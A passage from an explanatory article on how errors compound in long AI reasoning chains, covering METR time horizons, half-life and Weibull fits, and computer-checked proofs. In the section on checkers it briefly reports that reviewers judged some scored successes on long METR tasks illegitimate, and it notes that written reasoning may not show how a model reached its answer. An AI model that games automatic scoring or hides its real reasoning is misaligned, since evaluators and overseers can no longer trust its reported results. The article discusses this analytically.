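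The gain can be much larger when the model has to remember many deductions over a long interaction. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash play Clue, a board game in which players work out three hidden cards. The share of cards named correctly rose from 24% to 96% for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when a program recorded who could still hold each card.

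The program did most of the deduction and reported the solution once one candidate remained for each card. In games where only some players had the program, those without it also named about 90% of the cards. Some of their gain may have come from information that the other players' moves revealed.

### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues argue that solvers are necessary because the design of current models limits how long they can track an exact state. They tested twelve models on lists of 8, 12 or 16 items. Depth was the minimum number of swaps needed to solve each problem, from 1 to 60. Accuracy fell to 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. Of the problems deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% alone and 76–94% with a search program.

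The program received the starting list and the target and returned the whole solution, so the model only had to copy the problem into the program and copy the answer out. Copying also became less reliable as problems got deeper. GPT-4o's accuracy with the program fell from 94% on problems of up to 10 swaps to 82% on those beyond 50. Without the program, its accuracy fell from 88% to 7%.

#### The quadratic error model

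Guo and colleagues suppose that the error rate rises steadily during a chain, from *ε*<sub>0</sub> at the start by an extra *g* at each step. Adding up the error rates over *N* steps gives approximately

*P*(no errors) ≤ exp(−*ε*<sub>0</sub>*N* − *gN*²/2).

The *N*² term makes accuracy fall faster than under the geometric law. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimate *ε*<sub>0</sub> at 2% and *g* at 0.1 percentage points. With these values, the formula gives 78% accuracy at depth 10 and 35% at depth 30, and the model scored 78% and 34%. A constant error rate with the same 50% horizon would give 73% and 39%. The quadratic version fits significantly better, but they fitted its parameters to these same scores, so the close match is not an independent test.

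#### The case for a ceiling

The main evidence for a ceiling is that training barely helped. Guo and colleagues trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 correct solutions, and its accuracy on problems with more than 20 swaps rose by only 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate 100,000 proofs, twenty times as many examples, and its accuracy on their task rose from 34% to 97%. Proofs of depth 8 differ from long lists of swaps, but 5,000 examples are too few to show that training cannot help.

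The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that the error rate rises because attention (how the model looks up earlier text) spreads more thinly as the chain grows. They don't attribute the rise to limited capacity, because they estimate that a single attention layer can distinguish vastly more states than the puzzle has. But the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise, and they attribute the rest to a related effect they did not measure.

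Guo and colleagues report that the horizon grows with a model's width, from 19 or 20 steps for two small open-weight models to 28 for two large ones. They acknowledge that total size explains the trend equally well. The large models' reported horizons are also hard to reconcile with their scores. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer reported horizon than GPT-4o (28 steps versus 22), but it scored lower on problems with more than 20 swaps (25% versus 28%). Under the quadratic formula, a 28-step horizon would imply a score of at least 37% on those problems.

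The test conditions may also have lowered the horizons. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, and visible answers could not exceed 8,192 tokens. The newest of the twelve models dates from November 2025.

With a different setup, a small model went well beyond 31 steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model with about 5.5 billion active parameters calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls in a row. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass four 32-bit numbers correctly from call to call. It produced the exact hash for several inputs. In failed runs, the tools made no mistakes, and the errors began where the model passed on a wrong number. The same weights often looped or stopped early when the researchers ran them through a different service, so the number of steps a model can complete depends partly on the system around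 it.

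## What the decay implies for reliability

A horizon is usually the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% success rate, but few people would depend on a model that fails half the time. Under the geometric law, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5)). A model with a step accuracy of 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but it is 99% reliable only up to 10 steps. To complete a 20-step proof 99% of the time, a model needs an error rate of about 0.05% per step, which would give it an even chance of completing about 1,380 steps.

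### METR's time horizons and the half-life

The best-known horizon measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they cover practical tasks instead of proofs. METR gives AI agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. This differs from how long the model itself works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

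In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the geometric law with minutes in place of steps. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*P*(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>,

so *T*<sub>50</sub> acts as a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

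In the first comparison, the half-life model roughly matched METR's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord judged that the half-life model fitted the AI models' results about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one.

People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant half-life predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the half-life prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

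Ord later gave up the constant rate because of a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve,

*P*(success) = exp[−(*λt*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

The failure rate stays constant during a task when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but their *k* had hardly changed.

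Repeated runs show more directly that the half-life misses differences between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every minute of every task carried the same independent risk of failure, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply that all six runs succeed on at most 7% of these tasks. Its success rate therefore depends mostly on which tasks it can do, and only partly on chance errors along the way.

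The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A constant half-life would instead imply that success falls over that range, from 84% on 2-minute tasks to 7% on 30-minute tasks for a model with a half-life of 8 minutes.

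Some of the misfit may come from errors in the human task times. In a March research note, METR (2026) expected such errors to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. That would widen the gap between the two horizons, which could make the failure rate appear to fall during a task when it does not.

### The latest figures

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that leading models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months.

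If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its horizons at higher success rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Ord notes that METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's, or about 40 minutes here. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve more plausible in principle. METR does not report 99% horizons because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

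The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set behind that estimate has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The growth rate is less uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

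Agents succeed less often on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how the company's own researchers use agents. In October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). With a constant half-life, doubling the task length should have cut the completion rate from 46% to 21%. The smaller drop is consistent with a failure rate that falls as a task goes on, but researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over a long task only if they expect the agent to succeed.

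A model's success rate can fall only modestly as long tasks get longer and still be low on short ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours extrapolated from METR's trend. Naam's figures imply that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes. Part of the difference could come from impossible or badly specified tasks, which lower the success rate at every length.

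### What a right answer tells a reader

On a deep problem, a model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps, as the Prolog and Lean tests showed. How often this happens depends on how easily a broken chain can arrive at the right answer. Suppose an intact chain is always right and a broken one is right with probability *c*. Among right answers, the share that come from intact chains is

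*p*<sup>*N*</sup> / [*p*<sup>*N*</sup> + (1 − *p*<sup>*N*</sup>)*c*].

The table uses a step accuracy of 0.95.

| Steps | True-or-false question (*c* = 0.5) | Broken chains right 1% of the time (*c* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 53% | 98% |
| 50 | 14% | 89% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |

A correct true-or-false answer is good evidence of sound reasoning on a five-step problem but very weak evidence on a 50-step one. Questions with many possible answers are a better test because a lucky guess is less likely. At 100 steps, though, most of this model's correct answers to such questions would still come from faulty reasoning.

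A chain of thought proves its conclusion if every premise comes from the problem and every written step is valid, however the model found the answer. Readers have to check every step to confirm this, because someone who checks 10 random steps of a 100-step proof with one false step will miss the error 90% of the time. They also have to compare the premises with the problem, because an invented rule, such as "Everyone with a mentor must wear goggles", can look just like the real ones.

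The written chain is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because strong models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test. Its gains were clear, however, on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chains of lookups. If a written proof jumps from "Rosa is a trainee" to "Rosa can enter the laboratory", the model may have worked out the missing steps or guessed, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

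### Long proofs that a computer has checked

AI systems produced long and difficult proofs in 2026, which they could not have done if compounding errors set a firm limit on AI reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the "accuracy collapse" that Shojaee and colleagues reported with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May.

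In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted, computer-checkable proof of blowup with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

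These proofs do not contradict the geometric law, which describes a single chain that nobody checks. Suppose a proof needs 10,000 steps and the model's step accuracy is 0.999. An unchecked chain would be free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts. If a program checks the work and the model redoes whatever fails, the total amount of writing depends on how often the program checks:

| What the program checks | Steps the model writes on average |
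|---|---|
| Every step | 10,010 |
| Every block of 100 steps | 11,050 |
| Every block of 1,000 steps | 27,200 |
| Only the finished proof | 221 million |

Checking each step adds only ten steps to the work, because a mistake means redoing one step instead of the whole proof. Checking in blocks of 100 steps is almost as good. Mathematicians already divide long proofs into lemmas, which are smaller results they can prove separately, and each lemma can serve as a block.

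Running many attempts can also help when a model rarely solves a lemma. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which a checker can then pick out. Neither retrying nor extra attempts would help with a lemma that the model always gets wrong, like the third of tasks on which GPT-5 failed every time. A valid lemma may also be useless for the proof.

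The Navier–Stokes proofs show what models can achieve when a computer can check the result, but not how often a model's reasoning is right, because a published proof doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

A later release shows how one unchecked error can spread. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of results from the internal model behind the company's Navier–Stokes solution. The Rundown AI reports that the release included formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so it would catch such an error in any argument written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the written one.

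### Work without a dependable checker

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extra attempts help little on such tasks because someone has to read all the results to find a good one.

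Making many attempts can give misleading results if the checker is unreliable. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted attempts will be wrong, however many the model makes. Automatic scoring has this problem even in software, where tests are easiest to write. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the scored successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Voting at each step can replace a checker, but only if wrong answers rarely match.

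Without a checker, a user depends on the model being right every time. Suppose a model answers 97% of short, easy questions correctly on a single try. If every question has the same independent 3% chance of a wrong answer on each try, the model will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time.

If the model instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will get the other 97% right all five times. Its single-try score is 97% in both cases, so a high single-try score can hide unreliability even on questions that need little reasoning.

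### Testing a model before relying on it

A test should match the real task in depth, length and the amount of search needed. Under the geometric law, a model that completes 98% of five-step proofs would have a 50% horizon of about 170 steps. If its accuracy instead drops as abruptly as accuracy did on ProLong, it could be close to chance by 20 steps. To show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable at a given depth, a tester needs to see it solve about 300 problems of that depth without a failure.

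Results are more useful when reported as a whole curve than as an average or a single horizon. The two columns above both have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, but their 99% horizons differ 17-fold.

Correcting for guessing matters most when someone uses short proofs to predict accuracy on long ones. A model that scores 90% on five-step true-or-false questions appears to have a step accuracy of 0.979, which implies that 66% of its 20-step chains will be intact. The correction lowers its five-step score to 80% and its step accuracy to 0.956, so the prediction falls to 41%.

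When a task is too long for a model to complete reliably in one chain, checking even some of the intermediate results can help. A model with a step accuracy of 0.99 completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If a reliable check follows every ten steps and the model gets one chance to redo each failed block, the figure rises to 91%. The check should not rely on the same model's judgment, since the model may repeat its mistake. It can use a program, a separate calculation or a fact that someone can look up. For example, checking the laboratory's records for Rosa's badge would test the result of the first two hops.
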